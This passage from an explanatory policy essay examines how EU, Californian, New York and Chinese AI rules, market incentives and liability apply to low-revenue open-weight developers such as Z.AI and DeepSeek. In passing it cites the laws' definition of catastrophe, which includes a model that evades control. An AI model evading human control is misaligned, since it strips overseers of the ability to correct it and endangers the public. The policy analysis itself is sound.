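Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from these laws. The AI Act covers open-weight models, and New York's new law treats making a model available to copy or modify as deploying it.

In practice, though, the law is harder to enforce against a developer that gives its model away. Europe cannot punish a developer that earns nothing there by cutting off its sales, as California could with carmakers that broke its rules. If the developer also has no office or bank account in Europe, a fine may be hard to collect. A recall can remove the model from the developer's servers and perhaps from European download sites, but it cannot delete the copies people already have.

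People also modify those copies. In March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Anyone can rename a derivative and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

Latecomers may become easier to regulate as they start to charge for their models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) note in a joint report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that depends on fees from European companies would lose revenue if the European Commission blocked its model. On this account, foreign law influences latecomers more as they grow richer, even if their own priorities stay the same.

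### American laws exempt smaller companies

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws address catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without human supervision, or evades control.

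*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) and the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) use the same two tests to set developers' obligations. The first is whether a developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The second is whether the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

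| Duty | Model above 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Model above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report on risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |

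In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident would apparently face no fine under this clause. Large developers write their own safety frameworks, and the laws require them to follow these but don't set how strict they must be.

California's legislature explained the revenue threshold in the law's opening findings. It wanted to learn about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The threshold makes economic sense because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If writing the framework, assessing the risks and paying lawyers cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and nearly 5% for Z.AI.

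But a model's danger does not depend on how much its developer earns. Z.AI's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of the revenue threshold, yet American government testers found that its GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a start-up with eager investors can afford.

The legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in another SB 53 finding that models from smaller companies, or companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. But the department must keep them focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier, so the review is more likely to raise the computing threshold than to extend the law to latecomers.

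The computing test also lets latecomers through, because they can match an older frontier model with much less computing. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 operations when it is new. If the computing needed falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, a latecomer can reach the same capability with under 10^26 operations after about 14 months. If it falls by a factor of 16, this takes less than five months. DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, shows how far below the thresholds a strong model could be. A standard estimate of training computing is six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, so

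6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

New York's original test would have covered more latecomers. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, including over $5 million on a single model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. A company with hardly any revenue could have owed the full duties if it spent enough on computing.

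New York then amended the law to match California's. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports. Following California made New York more lenient, whereas California's exhaust limits had made other places stricter.

Neither state puts these duties on companies that merely use someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the RAISE Act does not count a business as a frontier developer if it only hosts a model or builds an application on it. An American company can therefore download a model from an exempt latecomer and offer it to the public without either of them having to publish a safety framework.

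### What China requires of its own developers

China regulated chatbots early. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion. The output must also respect "core socialist values". To pass the tests in a technical standard published in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

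Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both visible notices and hidden marks in the files. These rules mostly target forbidden political content, fraud and fakes. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a company that publishes its model weights does not need to register copies that foreigners download.

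The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, also discusses larger dangers, including loss of control, help with weapons and the misuse of open-source models. But it is guidance, so developers can legally ignore it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor, about how the country regulates its most advanced models. The rules do not require regular testing by mock attackers, and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report problems to the government promptly.

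State-backed testing partly fills that gap. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, invites companies to register their models for safety tests and issues certificates. In July 2025 it published ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, based largely on how the models handled programming tasks. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the best grade.

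CAICT seems willing to report bad news about Chinese models. It found that one domestic reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. With a partner, it found that 6% of DeepSeek R1's written reasoning touched on sensitive subjects. But ChinAI notes that CAICT keeps most of its results anonymous. Customers can't avoid a model that failed if they don't know which one it was, so the tests put little commercial pressure on its developer.

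Chinese developers therefore have strong legal reasons to control what their chatbots say in China and much weaker ones to prevent a catastrophe abroad. This is consistent with their safety grades, which are better for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. China's chatbot rules also show that a latecomer's government can impose safeguards long before the latecomer is rich, if the government cares enough about the harm.

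### Why a business might pay for a safer model

Suppose several competing travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and it sometimes gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each mistake damages an agency's reputation or leads to a fine. The agencies would pay more for a chatbot that made fewer mistakes, so the supplier has a reason to invest in safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses this example and turns it into an economic model. A firm's cost per unit of output is

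cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of safety examples the firm collects to train the chatbot, and n is the number the supplier has already used. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the supplier's general examples help the firm less than its own do. The number b measures how much accidents cost the firm, β measures how quickly extra examples prevent them, and a covers everything that safety training can't change.

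A firm collects examples until another one costs more than it saves. The total it aims for, counting the supplier's contribution, is

total = (β·b·A / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of an example and A measures how much the firm's profit falls when its costs rise. Suppose β is 1 and the firm aims for 100. If a regulator makes accidents four times as expensive, it aims for 200, and accidents become half as common.

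The supplier's work can replace the firm's. If ρ is 0.5, the supplier's 2,500 examples are worth 50 of the firm's, so the firm adds 50 to reach a total of 100. If an auditor makes the supplier use 6,400 examples, they are worth 80, and the firm adds only 20. The firm saves money, but the chatbot is no safer. A rule would have to require more than 10,000 examples from the supplier to make the chatbot safer.

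The supplier also tends to do too little, because it has to bargain over its fee and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety programme costing $7 million would save each of ten firms $1 million of safety work. If the supplier gets half of the savings, it would earn only an extra $5 million, so it would reject the programme, even though the industry as a whole would gain $3 million. Competition, however, leads the firms to spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profits, since each hopes to take business from the others.

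Open-weight models weaken the incentive. Tsoy finds that a free model that is available but unused lowers the supplier's fee without changing how much anyone invests in safety. But if firms use the free model, total safety is generally lower, because its developer collects no fee and so has no commercial reason to do safety work for them.

These results concern minor accidents such as rude or wrong answers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, which developers have much less incentive to prevent. A travel agency loses nothing if a stranger uses the same underlying model to attack a hospital. With β at 1, a firm that bears only a hundredth of the harm buys a tenth as much safety training as one that bears all of it, so its accidents are ten times as common.

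Something like this may already have happened in South Korea, where attackers broke into several large banks in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack did not need to harm any of DeepSeek's paying customers to succeed.

### What American companies look for

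The November report by the chairmen of the two House committees is the best recent evidence of what business customers want. Their investigators questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The report concludes that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. It does not list better safeguards as a reason.

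The price differences are certainly large. Fortune (2026) compared what developers charged for a million tokens of output in July.

| Model | Price per million tokens | Cost of 10 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Fable | $50.00 | $500,000 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $150,000 |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $44,000 |
| DeepSeek's V4 Pro | $0.87 | $8,700 |

A company that picks V4 Pro over Fable for this much work saves over $490,000. Fable is also more capable, so the saving doesn't measure the price of its safeguards, but a customer would have to value safeguards very highly to give up that much money. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase said it had halved its AI spending by moving employees to Kimi and GLM models.

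Airbnb uses adapted Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so neither side bargained over a safer version. Tsoy's model predicts that developers do the least safety work in this situation.

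These companies can still take precautions. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. A company that adapts a model can also train it to behave well with guests. These precautions protect Airbnb and its customers, as Tsoy's model would predict, but they don't stop a criminal from using another copy of Qwen.

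The chairmen are not neutral, since they want the United States to build its own open-weight models. Three companies also cannot represent American business. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), goes further and thinks companies will always ignore safety to cut upfront costs. That seems too strong, given where Airbnb put its servers, but it is probably close to the truth for dangers that don't affect the buyer.

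Switching models later may also be slow for customers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. If a latecomer's safeguards turn out to be poor, a customer in that position can't quickly punish the developer by leaving.

### Government buyers, courts and insurers

Governments are large customers and could require safeguards in their contracts. So far, the American proposals mostly concern where a model comes from. Some government departments have banned DeepSeek and other Chinese models, according to a news story carried by Slashdot, and the House chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of all federal contract work. Such a ban may be sensible for national security, but it gives Z.AI no reason to improve its safeguards, because even the most careful Chinese model would be banned. A rule that admitted any model that passed a safety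 test would give every developer a reason to try to pass. The chairmen also recommend evaluating Chinese models systematically, which is a step towards such a test.

Customers rarely make a developer pay for harm to strangers, but lawsuits can. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing rights alone. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the firms to their supplier changes nothing, because the supplier raises its fee to compensate. Adding new liability leads to more safety work, provided that safety training can prevent the kind of accident involved. A latecomer that charges no fee can't offset new liability by raising it, so the liability might persuade it to stop publishing its weights, if a court could reach it.

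Insurers could pass the same pressure on to businesses by charging them more to cover a poorly safeguarded model. It is not clear that they do so yet, and they have little reason to charge for harms the policyholder can't be made to pay for.

European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that extends liability for software. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by defective software. The directive exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable instead. This gives the company a reason to check the model it downloaded and add safeguards for its own users. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a bank hacked with another copy of the model could not use it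 to seek compensation.
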